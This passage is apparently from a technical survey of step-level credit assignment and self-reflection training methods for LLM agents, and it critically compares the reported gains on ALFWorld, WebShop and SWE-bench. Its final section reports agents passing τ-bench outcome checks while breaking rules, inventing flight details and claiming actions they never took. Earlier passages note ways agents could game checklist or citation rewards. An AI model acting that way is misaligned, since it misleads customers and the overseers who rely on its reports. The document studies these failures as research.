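Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, estimate the ratio without asking the model anything. They assume that an action always leads from a given state to the same next state, and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. If Φ(s) is the chance of success from state s, and s′ is the state that follows the action, then

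ρ = Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

One number per state is now enough. The program merges all the rollouts of a task into a graph in which each distinct state appears once. This builds on a method from *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, called GraphGPO, which scores a step by how much closer it brings the agent to the goal on that graph. GraphHCA sets Φ to 1 at success and 0 at failure, and solves

Φ(s) = 0.95 × average of Φ(next state) over the actions taken from s

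for all other states. The step score is log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s). The program standardises it among actions taken from the same state and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

In the four rollouts, opening the cabinet leads to a state from which one of two attempts succeeded, so that state's value is ½ × 0.95⁵ = 0.39. The value after walking away is ½ × 0.95¹⁵ = 0.23, provided the later paths don't cross. The standardised score is +1 for opening and −1 for walking away. Adding the episode advantage gives +2, 0, 0 and −2 for A, B, C and D, so training no longer penalises opening the cabinet in rollout C. However, values of 0.39 and 0.38 would also have standardised to +1 and −1.

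Averaging over everything the agent did after a state seems to work better than using only the best route it found. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum, success on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, about the same as GraphGPO's 91.0%. They also tested a 3-billion-parameter model that accepts images on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. GraphHCA solved 84.0% of the puzzles, compared with 79.0% for GiGPO and 71.1% for GRPO.

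### Predicting success before the end

PPO's second network, called a *critic*, predicts the eventual result from each point in an episode. The change in its prediction after an action can serve as a score for that action, even if the agent never visits the same state twice.

Liu and colleagues used their diagnostic test, which restarts episodes from selected points, to check whether PPO's critics rank actions correctly. On both ALFWorld and WebShop, the ranking was close to chance for decisions far from the end of the episode. A critic can still predict results fairly well overall by distinguishing easier tasks from harder ones, but that doesn't help rank two actions within the same task.

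Their alternative, SCALE, gives the critic a second output: the probability p that the agent will complete the task. During training, every point in a rollout gets that rollout's final outcome as its label. The score for an action is

A_S = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …, where δ_t = p_(t+1) − p_t

and λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose p falls from 0.5 to 0.3 when the agent walks away from cabinet 3, and the episode later fails. With λ = 0, walking away scores −0.2. With λ = 1, it also gets all the later changes, and the total is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A low λ relies on the critic's accuracy, while a high λ lets later events affect the score more.

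SCALE multiplies this score by a reliability weight before adding it to PPO's usual advantage. The weight is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the fraction by which the critic's squared error is lower than that of always guessing the average success rate, and the second is the share of the variation in outcomes that the critic explains. If 20% of episodes succeed, always guessing 0.2 gives a squared error of 0.16. If the critic's squared error is 0.12, the first number is 0.25. If its predictions are also right on average, the second number is 0.25 too, so the weight is only about 0.06.

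However, both measures test how well the critic predicts outcomes rather than how well it ranks actions, and Liu and colleagues had found that PPO's critics failed at ranking actions. A critic could get a high weight mostly by recognising easy tasks. SCALE outperformed the other training methods in most tests on five benchmarks, including AppWorld, but by no more than 4.1 percentage points.

*T2SPO* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) scores each step by how much it reduces the predicted number of turns the agent still needs. The predictions come from TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from a table of examples without further training. T2SPO gives it 256 states from past successful rollouts, each labeled with the number of turns that remained. TabPFN then estimates the number of turns remaining, d, for each state in the new rollouts, and a step scores d_t − d_(t+1). A step that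 lowers the estimate from nine turns to eight scores +1, and one that raises it from nine to 12 scores −3. T2SPO rescales these scores and adds them to the GRPO advantage with a small weight. The scores can differ even when every rollout fails, so an all-failure group still provides a training signal.

In a test on successful WebShop rollouts, with as many examples as in training, TabPFN's distance estimates were off by about 0.8 turns on average. That error is large when a good action reduces the distance by one turn, although errors at neighbouring states may partly cancel. TabPFN is also given only successful rollouts, so it has no examples of dead ends. Adding failed rollouts, labelled with the maximum episode length, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld score from 83.6% to 89.3% but lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 73.7% to 68.2%. Estimating the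 distances took 21% of the training time.

T2SPO had another advantage over the GRPO runs it was compared with, because its store of examples started with 128 trajectories from a different agent that had already trained for 100 updates. Some of the gain may come from this extra experience.

### Checklists and citations

Another way to score steps is to train a *process reward model* to judge them individually. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *TRCA* that this usually requires either many human labels or repeated runs from intermediate points. AgentPRM applies the approach to agents. RICOL uses a language model to judge past actions.

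TRCA needs no judge during training. Before training starts, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task, with items for useful information found, required operations completed and invalid commands. A program then compares every step with the checklist and gives additional credit the first time the agent satisfies a positive item in an episode. TRCA is meant for the early stage of training, when successes are rare. In a sample of rollouts from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups contained no success. However, an agent could learn to satisfy checklist items without finishing the task.

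*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a method developed at Meta, relies on the agent to identify its important steps. The agent trains on searches so long that it has to summarise its history to make room in the prompt, and each summary cites the turns it considers important. An agent could gain extra credit by citing every turn, so the program compares its citations with those in other rollouts of the same question. In a successful rollout, a cited turn gets the most credit if the agent cites a similar turn in at least two successful rollouts and in no failed ones. It gets no extra credit if the agent also cites a similar turn in a failed rollout. Turns cited repeatedly, but only in failed rollouts, get a larger penalty.

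On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, Self-Credit beat the best competing method by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. The test had only 83 questions, so these gains amount to about seven and five questions.

### Deciding how far to trust a step score

A correct step can get a negative score even when the task succeeds. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop in which a customer wanted meat snacks in a particular flavour. The agent selected the right flavour and succeeded in two rollouts, one of 8 steps and one of 23. The second was longer because the agent browsed needlessly after making its selection. GiGPO gave the correct click +3.33 in the short rollout and −1.51 in the long one, whereas GRPO would have rewarded it in both.

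The opposite error occurred in an ALFWorld task that required a cooled pot. The agent washed the pot, which doesn't cool it, but later actions completed the task. GiGPO gave the washing step a credit of +4.13.

AdaStep reduces the step advantage when differences in return seem to come from later events. For each state, it calculates

w = variance of the actions' average returns / total variance of returns

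and uses A_E + w × A_S as the advantage. If the choice of action explains all the variation in returns, w is 1. If the same action leads to very different results, w is close to 0. Wang and colleagues prove that this weight minimises the expected squared error of the step advantage before standardisation, assuming that the visits to a state are independent samples.

In the four rollouts at cabinet 3, the average return was 0.39 for opening and 0.23 for walking away. The variance of these averages is 0.006, and the variance of all four returns is 0.108, so w is about 0.06. The final advantages are +1.08, +1.03, −1.05 and −1.05, almost the same as under GRPO. GraphHCA gave +2, 0, 0 and −2 for the same rollouts. AdaStep's small w seems justified because each action had only one success and one failure, although the method again penalises the agent for opening the cabinet in rollout C.

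AdaStep can calculate w only if the agent took at least two different actions from a state, each at least twice. For other states with differing returns, Wang and colleagues had to choose a default weight. Full weight worked better than no weight, with 97.6% against 92.2% on ALFWorld and 82.4% against 80.1% on WebShop for the 7-billion-parameter model. Step scores therefore seem to help even where AdaStep can't measure how reliable they are.

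AdaStep beat GiGPO by 0.5 to 9.4 points across three models and three benchmarks, with three runs each. Wang and colleagues also tested the step scores directly on 3,666 groups of WebShop actions, and AdaStep's were closer than GiGPO's to estimates made from separate samples of the same actions.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces a different rule, called GACA. It gives the step advantage more weight when the model's response was surprising:

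A = (1 − m) × A_E + m × A_S, where m = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

Here c is the average surprise per token in the response, divided by the average for the whole trajectory. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. The step advantage gets 75% of the weight when the response's surprise is average (c = 1) and all of it when the surprise is twice the average (c = 2). The idea is that high surprise often means the model is choosing between different actions, so the choice may matter more. But the response includes the model's reasoning, so unusual wording can also raise c.

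On ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA reached 96.9% success, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture. In a control that shuffled the surprise scores among the steps of each trajectory, success fell to 88.5%. The shuffled version used the same set of weights, so it seems to matter which steps get which weight. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the spread the paper reports covers only repeated tests of the same trained model.

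### How large the gains over GRPO are

The table gives success rates in percent under GRPO and under each method. The AdaStep models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters are Qwen3, and the others are Qwen2.5.

| Method | Parameters | ALFWorld | WebShop | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 1.5 billion | 72.8 → 86.7 | 56.8 → 65.0 | 3 |
| GiGPO | 7 billion | 77.6 → 90.8 | 66.1 → 72.8 | 3 |
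| HCAPO | 1.5 billion | 72.8 → 87.0 | 56.8 → 68.5 | 3 |
| HCAPO | 7 billion | 77.6 → 91.4 | 66.1 → 73.8 | 3 |
| GraphHCA | 1.5 billion | 71.1 → 95.7 | 64.1 → 81.3 | 3 |
| GraphHCA | 7 billion | 73.4 → 96.9 | 75.4 → 82.4 | 3 |
| T2SPO | 1.5 billion | 72.8 → 74.7 | 56.8 → 73.7 | 3 |
| T2SPO | 7 billion | 77.6 → 83.6 | 66.1 → 75.8 | 3 |
| AdaStep | 1.7 billion | 71.1 → 73.7 | 38.8 → 65.2 | 3 |
| AdaStep | 4 billion | 77.6 → 93.0 | 70.4 → 80.3 | 3 |
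| AdaStep | 7 billion | 80.5 → 97.7 | 66.1 → 82.4 | 3 |
| GACA | 1.5 billion | 72.8 → 96.9 | 56.8 → 81.0 | 1 |
| GACA | 7 billion | 77.6 → 98.2 | 66.1 → 83.6 | 1 |

Every method has a higher average than GRPO in every row, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which GRPO result is used as the baseline. The HCAPO, T2SPO and GACA papers take their GRPO results from Feng and colleagues instead of running GRPO again. For the 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, Feng and colleagues report 66.1%, while Zhu and colleagues report 75.4%. Measured against 75.4%, T2SPO's gain shrinks from 9.7 points to 0.4, and HCAPO does slightly worse than GRPO.

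GACA's controls show how much a copied baseline can exaggerate a gain. When the program used only the episode advantage, with the same training and the same way of choosing the final model, success on ALFWorld was 85.9%, 13 points above the copied GRPO figure in the table. More than half of GACA's apparent gain of 24 points therefore came from something other than step scores. Part of it probably came from longer training, since GACA used 300 updates and studies such as GraphHCA and T2SPO used 150. The remaining 11 points are better evidence for step scores, though they come from one run of each version.

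Some differences are also too small to interpret. T2SPO gained 1.9 points on ALFWorld with the smaller model, but the standard deviation between runs was 10 points. T2SPO and GACA each used 128 ALFWorld test tasks per evaluation, and at a success rate of 90%, the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of almost three points. The ranking of the best methods could easily change if the experiments were repeated. Even GiGPO doesn't always beat GRPO. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues found that both solved 71.1% of ALFWorld tasks, although GiGPO gained 26 points on WebShop.

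ALFWorld also has little room left for improvement. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the much larger GLM-5.2 solved 96% of the tasks without training on them. T2SPO's evaluation used the kinds of rooms that appear in training, as did GACA's with the smaller model. The success rate of AdaStep's 7-billion-parameter model fell from 97.7% to 93.3% in unfamiliar rooms. Episodes on both benchmarks are short, with at most 50 steps on ALFWorld and usually 15 on WebShop, and states often recur. SCALE and Self-Credit provide some evidence from other environments, but the large gains in the table may not carry over to long tasks on changing websites.

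Zhang's survey of credit assignment, which now covers 69 papers, offers a checklist for judging such claims. It audits 42 of the papers on whether they report:

- which method they compared against;
- whether both methods had the same budget;
- what happened when they removed parts of the method;
- how much extra computation it needed;
- how uncertain the results were;
- how exactly they could replay an earlier state.

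The studies in the table test the removal of parts and measure computation fairly well, but they handle comparisons and budgets less well. GiGPO, GraphHCA, T2SPO and GACA all used groups of eight, whereas CANOPY did well with groups of 32 and no step scores. These results don't show whether step scores would still help with larger groups. An especially informative budget test would be to train with and without step scores at both group sizes, using the same total number of rollouts.

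Higher success rates also don't prove that the step scores are correct. Zhang shows that recorded text and outcomes may not even reveal whether an action helped or hurt. For example, a shop's search page might sometimes have a hidden fault, and the agent might always use the menu when the fault is present and the search box when it isn't. If it succeeds every time, the records can't show whether the search box would have worked on a faulty page. To find out, a researcher would have to restore the same state, including whatever the text doesn't show, and try both actions. Simulators often allow this, so researchers can check step scores there before using the same method on live websites.

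## Training on the agent's own explanations of its attempts

A step score can make the agent less likely to walk away from cabinet 3, but it doesn't explain why leaving is a mistake. A reflection can include that explanation, but in Reflexion it affects the agent only while it is in the prompt. Several training methods try to move the benefit of the reflection into the model's weights so that the agent no longer needs the text. Some let the agent act with advice in its prompt, then train the model to act the same way without it. Another trains the model to write the explanation itself, in the hope that its actions will improve too.

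These methods are most attractive when every attempt in a group fails. GRPO gets no training signal from eight failed attempts with equal rewards, but the trajectories may still contain error messages and test results that a model can read.

### Acting with advice, then without it

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, put a reflection and a retry inside the training loop. Their method, ERL, works as follows:

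1. The model attempts the task and gets a reward, along with any text feedback from the environment.
2. If the attempt earned less than the full reward, the same model writes a reflection. Its prompt includes the attempt, the feedback and a memory of earlier reflections that led to success.
3. The model tries again with the new reflection in its prompt.
4. A GRPO update trains the model on both attempts and on the reflection. The reflection gets the reward of the second attempt.
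5. If the second attempt earned a reward, further training makes its actions more probable when the prompt contains only the task.

Step 5 removes the need for the reflection, but it can also teach the wrong behavior. Suppose the model writes in its reflection that the mug is in cabinet 3, then goes straight there on the retry and succeeds. Training on that retry without the reflection teaches the model to open cabinet 3 first in kitchens where it has no reason to. Shi and colleagues found a related problem when they let the model reflect on successful attempts too. The model sometimes wrote shortcuts that worked only for the task at hand, and training became unstable, so they restricted reflection to attempts that fell short.

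The ERL experiments used HotPotQA and two grid puzzles. In FrozenLake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it must push a box onto a target. Each puzzle allowed at most eight moves. The grids used arbitrary letters and came without rules, so the model had to work out what the letters meant. ERL made about half as many first attempts per task as GRPO, to leave room for retries. The table shows the average reward after training.

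| Model and task | GRPO | ERL | ERL without memory | ERL without written reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotPotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotPotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

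In the last column, the model saw its whole first attempt and a general instruction to do better, but wrote no reflection. Qwen reached 0.59 on Sokoban without reflections, compared with 0.06 for GRPO. About two thirds of ERL's largest gain therefore came from retrying with the first attempt in view and training on the results, not from the written explanation. On FrozenLake, however, the same version did much worse than GRPO. Written reflections improved ERL's score in all six settings, by 0.04 to 0.34. In Ye and colleagues' repair experiment, by contrast, a written lesson was no more useful than a transcript.

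The memory mattered less. Olmo scored 0.04 higher on Sokoban without it. Shi and colleagues suggest that mistaken early reflections may stay in the memory and cause errors in later ones, but with only 100 test puzzles, the difference could also be chance.

### Restarting at the turning point

ERL starts each retry from the beginning, even if the first attempt went well until near the end. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restarts from the point where the attempt went wrong. Half of its eight rollouts for a task are ordinary attempts. After each one, the model writes a diagnosis of what caused any problem and the turn at which it began, and suggests an improvement. Unless the model judges that the attempt fully succeeded, the program returns to that turn and the model continues from there with the advice in its prompt.

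For training, the program joins the original beginning to the new ending and leaves out the advice. R³L excludes the turns before the restart from the update because they are the same in both versions and so can't show which version was better. If the model picks walking away from cabinet 3 as the turning point, training does not penalize the earlier steps for the failure. But if it picks the failed fridge commands, the decision to walk away is among the excluded turns, and training does not correct the real mistake.

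R³L also roughly triples the weight of successful rollouts, so that many failures don't outweigh a few successes. In addition, it trains the model directly on the diagnoses and guided retries that improved the result, so that the model stays good at diagnosing failures and at retrying with guidance.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, R³L raised the average reward on ALFWorld from 0.720 under GRPO to 0.928, and on WebShop from 0.614 to 0.663. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the ALFWorld reward rose only from 0.933 to 0.948. It is unclear how much of the smaller model's ALFWorld gain came from reflection. In one table, the version without reflection and restarts scores 0.894, which would mean they produced about 16% of the gain. In another, GRPO with only the extra weight on successes scores 0.807, which would raise their share to 58%. These two versions appear to be nearly the same method, so the difference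 suggests that results vary a lot between runs or settings.

Restarting partway through reduced the number of turns in rollouts by 28–34% on multi-step tasks. Like some of the step-scoring methods in the previous section, it requires an environment that can return to an earlier state.

### When guided retries find more successes

A guided retry uses up an attempt that the agent could have made without guidance. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, work out when the exchange is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that an ordinary attempt succeeds, and s the chance that a guided one succeeds after all the ordinary ones have failed. With K ordinary attempts and G guided ones, the chance of finding at least one success is

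1 − (1 − p)^K × (1 − s)^G

If all K + G attempts are ordinary, it is

1 − (1 − p)^K × (1 − p)^G

The two expressions differ only in the last factor, so guidance makes at least one success more likely exactly when s is greater than p. For example, if p is 1%, eight ordinary attempts have a 7.7% chance of producing at least one success. Replacing four of them with guided attempts raises that chance to 61% if s is 20%, but lowers it to 5.8% if the guidance is bad and s is 0.5%.

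Phan and colleagues' own method, RGPO, can raise s as needed because its guidance comes from a reference solution. If the model fails every attempt at a problem during a pass through the data, RGPO shows it a little more of the solution on the next pass. If any attempt succeeds, RGPO shows a little less. It then trains the model to give the successful guided answers without the hint. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8 on four mathematics tests after training with RGPO, compared with 19.7 after training with GRPO.

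An agent that writes its own advice has no such guarantee. In VRL-Bench, GLM-4.7-FlashX solved fewer shopping requests with Reflexion than with plain retries, so s may have been lower than p for that model. With R³L on ALFWorld, 73.9% of guided retries beat the original attempt for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 12.8% did for Llama-3.2-3B. With that Llama model, R³L also scored lower than GRPO (0.495 against 0.521). The retry percentages do not directly measure the benefit of advice, since some plain retries would also have beaten the original attempt.

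The inequality counts attempts but not the computation needed to write the advice. It also covers only finding a success, not whether the model can repeat that success without the advice.

### Comparing the model with and without the feedback

ERL and RGPO can train the model to act without the advice only after a guided retry succeeds. In 2026, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which needs no corrected attempt. The same model serves as both student and teacher. The student acts with only the task and its history in the prompt. The teacher's prompt also includes the feedback, and the probabilities it assigns to the student's response serve as the training signal.

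At each token, one can compare the two probabilities:

shift = log π(token | history and feedback) − log π(token | history)

Suppose the student is equally likely to open cabinet 3 or walk away, and the feedback is that the agent left a closed cabinet unsearched. If the teacher opens the cabinet 90% of the time, the shift is +0.59 for opening it and −1.61 for walking away. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so each token gets its own training signal even if all the attempts failed. HCAPO, in the previous section, uses a similar comparison but puts a successful result in the prompt instead of feedback.

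The signal depends on how well the model uses the feedback. If the teacher misreads an error message, the student learns the misreading. The problem with step 5 of ERL can also occur here, because the feedback may contain facts that were unavailable to the student.

*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison in its last training stage, with lessons in place of feedback on a single attempt. Nine models first attempted tasks in 557 simulated services that sometimes returned errors. Another model compared successes with failures on the same task and wrote 1,170 lessons about recovering from mistakes. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on successful recoveries made with these lessons, but removed the lessons from the prompt. The last stage adds a term based on the teacher comparison to reinforcement learning on outcomes. This term raises the probability of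 the tokens the agent wrote, most strongly for those the lessons favour.

The trained model averaged 58.6 on five tests of tool use, while the original model averaged 40.2 alone and 44.7 with Reflexion. Agent-World, probably the fairest comparison, trains the same model in many simulated services without these lessons and scored 53.6. Without the teacher comparison, scores on two tests with unreliable tools and users fell from 45.9 to 43.7 and from 12.3 to 9.5. Some of the nine models were much larger than Qwen3-8B, so the lessons were not just the agent's own explanations.

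### Training on the explanation alone

All of these methods train the model on actions as well. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, tested whether the explanation is enough. In Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (ROFT), the agent attempts a software repair and the same model then writes four short explanations of the attempt. The prompt asks for an important assumption or decision, the evidence for or against it, a correction if it was wrong, and the circumstances in which the lesson applies. Training then minimises

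loss = −(1/T) × Σ log π(y_j | h, y_1 … y_(j−1))

where y_j is the j-th token of an explanation, h is everything in the prompt, including a shortened record of the attempt, and T is the total number of explanation tokens in the batch. The agent's actions appear only in h, so training never directly makes them more or less probable. The method uses explanations of both successes and failures, without checking whether they are correct. On the next task, the agent gets no explanations and writes none.

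In one example, a library crashed when a user's data had a field called "session", because an internal function had a parameter with the same name. The agent renamed the parameter in that function but missed a second function with the same problem, and the tests failed. In its explanation, the agent identified the missed function and recommended checking related functions whenever an internal name could clash with a user's.

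Light and colleagues suggest that learning to predict such text changes how the model represents the recorded actions, which in turn affects how it acts. There is a puzzle here, though. If a model trains on text it has just sampled from the same prompt, without selecting the better samples, the average update is zero:

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The same fact allows GRPO to subtract a baseline without changing the expected update. It does not apply to ROFT, partly because ROFT samples explanations at a temperature of 0.9, which makes probable words even more frequent, and discards explanations that run too long. ROFT's updates should therefore mostly make the model more likely to write the explanations it already tends to write, and the explanations did become less varied during training. It isn't obvious why this should make the agent better at repairing software.

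### Results against GRPO

Light and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B and the 9-billion-parameter version of the model on 767 repair tasks, using ROFT and GRPO. They tested both methods on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems that often require changes to several files. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after 20 updates, except for the smaller model trained with GRPO, which was tested after 40.

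| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | ROFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, Verified | 44.2 | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| 4B, Pro | 23.9 | 25.3 | 29.0 |
| 9B, Verified | – | 55.8 | 58.8 |

The paper's abstract gives 26.8% for ROFT on Pro, but the main text and an appendix give 29.0%. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because it matches the count in the appendix, 212 of 731 problems. With that figure, ROFT leads GRPO by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 using the abstract's figure.

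Either lead could be due to chance. With the smaller model, ROFT and GRPO differ by six problems out of 500 on Verified. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points on Verified and 2.3 on Pro. Testing both methods on the same problems should reduce these errors somewhat, but differences between training runs would add to them. GRPO also used groups of eight, a size that did badly in CANOPY's experiments.

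The saving in time is clearer. On the same eight GPUs, ROFT completed 40 updates in 4.32 hours and 6,035 attempts, while GRPO needed 8.30 hours and 11,576 attempts. ROFT reached 49.0% on Verified after ten updates and 1.29 hours, and further training did not help. Its average reward on the training tasks peaked near update 18 and had fallen by update 40, perhaps because the explanations became repetitive. GRPO's training reward kept rising, but its score on Verified fell from 48.0% at update 40 to 46.0% at update 90.

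Light and colleagues also compared ROFT with four other methods on Verified, but not with SDPO. Their version of ERL scored 45.6%, training on critiques from a stronger model scored 46.0%, and training on the model's own successful revisions scored 46.8%. The most informative comparison is with the fourth method, which trained the model on its own attempts, good and bad, without explanations or selection. It scored 47.0%, which is 2.8 points above the starting model. ROFT scored 2.2 points higher than that, a difference of 11 problems.

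A second run with a different prompt gives better evidence that the content of the explanations matters. After each success, the model had to explain how it could have solved the task more directly. Around the tenth update, its attempts took 13.1% fewer turns and 11.7% fewer tokens than with the usual prompt, although the training did not penalise length. It succeeded in 58.4% of the training attempts, compared with 61.6% with the usual prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. There was only one run with each prompt, but the shorter attempts are consistent with the new prompt's focus on more direct solutions.

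### Which turns became likelier

To test whether ROFT assigns credit to individual actions, Light and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label each turn in 254 attempts by the original model. It judged 8,537 turns correct, 2,082 incorrect, and most of the rest a mixture of the two. They then measured whether each recorded turn was more probable after ten training updates than before. The table gives the percentage of turns that became more probable, averaged over attempts.

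| Training method | Correct turns | Incorrect turns |
|---|---|---|
| ROFT | 32.4 | 21.2 |
| GRPO | 44.1 | 45.3 |

ROFT favoured correct turns by 11 percentage points, while GRPO treated correct and incorrect turns about equally, as expected, since it assigns a single advantage to each attempt. After 40 updates, the gap was still 10 points for ROFT and 2 for GRPO.

Light and colleagues call the pattern consistent with indirect credit assignment, but correct turns may also just be more typical of the model. Training that makes the model's text more typical would then favour those turns without identifying any mistakes. Comparing correct and incorrect turns that were equally probable before training would help to separate these explanations. The labels of turns as correct or incorrect also come from a model that saw the final test result, and nobody checked them independently.

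Most correct turns became less likely under ROFT, so it did not simply reinforce good actions. Light and colleagues attribute this to a larger overall change in the policy. They also found that a single ROFT update changed the model's predictions about 3.5 times as much for reasoning as for tool calls, and more when the agent was reading and searching than when it was editing.

### Tasks that began with no successes

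Light and colleagues tested whether ROFT can learn from groups in which every attempt fails. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on each of four tasks, with 64 attempts per update. On three of the tasks, all of the first 64 attempts failed.

| Task | Successes in the first 64 attempts | Success rate after 40 updates |
|---|---|---|
| SymPy | 0 | 1.75% |
| SymbiFlow | 0 | 3.29% |
| Django | 0 | 0.73% |
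| Pylint | 2 | 12.00% |

The later rates are averages over at least 1,024 recent attempts, so they are much more precise than the starting rates. An agent with a constant success rate of 1.75% would fail all of its first 64 attempts 32% of the time, and one with a rate of 3.29% would do so 12% of the time. So the original model may already have been able to solve the SymPy and SymbiFlow tasks about as often as the trained one. Running the original model about 1,000 times on each task would have shown whether it could.

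The success rate on SymbiFlow reached 4.49% after 60 updates, which is some sign of further learning. On Django, it peaked at 1.15% and then fell to 0.73%. The clearest improvement was on Pylint, where the rate rose from about 3% to 12%, and to 15.9% after 100 updates. But GRPO could have learned from that task too, because even at a true success rate of 1.75%, 13% of its groups of eight would contain a success. These results don't show that explanations can teach a model to do something it could never do before.

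### What "no verifier" means

In the run that produced ROFT's main result, the prompt for each explanation included the final verdict and up to 3,000 characters of test output. The verifier's result could therefore affect every explanation the model trained on, although it did not enter the loss as a reward. Light and colleagues nevertheless describe ROFT as reaching this result without a verifier.

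A separate run, which removed the verdict and the final test output from the prompt, supports the claim better. The trained model again solved 246 of the 500 problems on Verified. This suggests that an agent that can test its own work may not need the final verdict to write useful explanations. But the record still showed any tests the agent had run during its attempt, so the result doesn't suggest that an agent could manage without test results of any kind.

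The verifier also helped to choose the training tasks. Light and colleagues kept only tasks that the original model solved at least once and failed at least once in three attempts. They did this to favour GRPO, which needs groups of attempts that include both successes and failures, but tasks of that difficulty may suit ROFT as well. A developer without a verifier could not have selected tasks this way. A stricter test would choose the training tasks without looking at outcomes and would also hide the verdict.

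### Whether wrong explanations are learned too

ROFT trains on wrong explanations the same way it trains on right ones. Its prompt instructs the model to say when the evidence is insufficient, but no step checks the explanation, and Light and colleagues acknowledge that training could reinforce mistaken ones.

The other methods mostly filter explanations by the outcome of a retry. ERL rewards a reflection only if the next attempt earns a reward, and R³L trains on a diagnosis only if the retry did better. This removes advice that doesn't work but can still let a wrong explanation through. In the Reflexion example with the desk lamp, ERL would have rewarded the needless advice about search order along with the useful fact of the lamp's location.

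A simulation by Phan and colleagues shows how much such a filter can matter. Each hard problem required four difficult decisions, drawn from eight types, and the reference solutions were always wrong about three of the types. GRPO solved none of the hard problems. A model trained directly on the references solved 12.8%, roughly the share of problems expected to involve none of the three faulty types. RGPO, which trained only on guided answers that were correct, solved 99.5%. Without that check, RGPO did about as badly as direct training on the references.

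The faults in this simulation were systematic, so more training could not average them out. A model's explanations may have the same problem if it misreads a certain kind of error message every time. Random mistakes should do less damage, because they push the weights in different directions. ROFT's results don't show how accurate its explanations were or whether their accuracy mattered. Training a second model on explanations swapped between attempts could test whether it did. If the second model improved as much as the original, the gain would not have come from understanding what went wrong.

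## How far the outcome label can be trusted

Nearly every method so far relies on the outcome label being correct. For example, ERL rewards a reflection if the next attempt scores 1, so it also rewards a bad reflection when the verifier returns 1 by mistake. Even a correct label covers only the end of an episode, not the work that led to it. Researchers who read recorded trajectories can compare the work with the outcome, and they find four cases.

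| Agent's work | Outcome | Example | What a learner that sees only the outcome picks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | The agent searches sensibly and shelves a clean mug | To repeat sound actions |
| Sound | 0 | The tests reject a correct fix, or a login page blocks a purchase | To avoid sound actions |
| Faulty | 1 | The tests miss a bug, or the agent issues a refund without checking the rules | To repeat the fault |
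| Faulty | 0 | The agent walks past the cabinet with the mug | To avoid the fault, and any sound actions in the same attempt |

Some of these labels are wrong. Tests that reject a correct fix produce a *false failure*, and tests that miss a bug produce a *false success*. Other labels are correct but misleading. The agent at the login page did fail to buy the product, and the careless agent did issue the refund. Better tests of the final result would correct the wrong labels but not the misleading ones.

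On websites, agents often do sound work and still fail. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a model-based judge that scores an agent's work separately from its result. When a GPT-5 agent was tested on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, 63.5% of its attempts passed for work but only 39.9% passed for result. At least 23.6% of attempts therefore passed for work but failed for result. Some of these may include a minor mistake, since work can pass without a perfect score. CANOPY's quarantine would remove such attempts only if CANOPY's own server had caused the failure.

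### Successes that break the rules

τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent has to follow written rules, but the benchmark scores the result, chiefly the final state of the database. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a success *corrupt* if the agent broke the rules, misstated them, misreported data, claimed actions it hadn't taken, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered. GPT-5 judged every transcript. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, and the percentage that succeeded without any such violation.

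| Agent | Shop, all successes | Shop, no violation | Airline, all successes | Airline, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes on τ-bench were corrupt, meaning that the agent passed the outcome check despite faults in how it handled the task. Mistral invented flight details and miscalculated refunds. GPT-5 sometimes promised a customer an action and never carried it out. Training on τ-bench's outcome labels would reinforce these behaviors.

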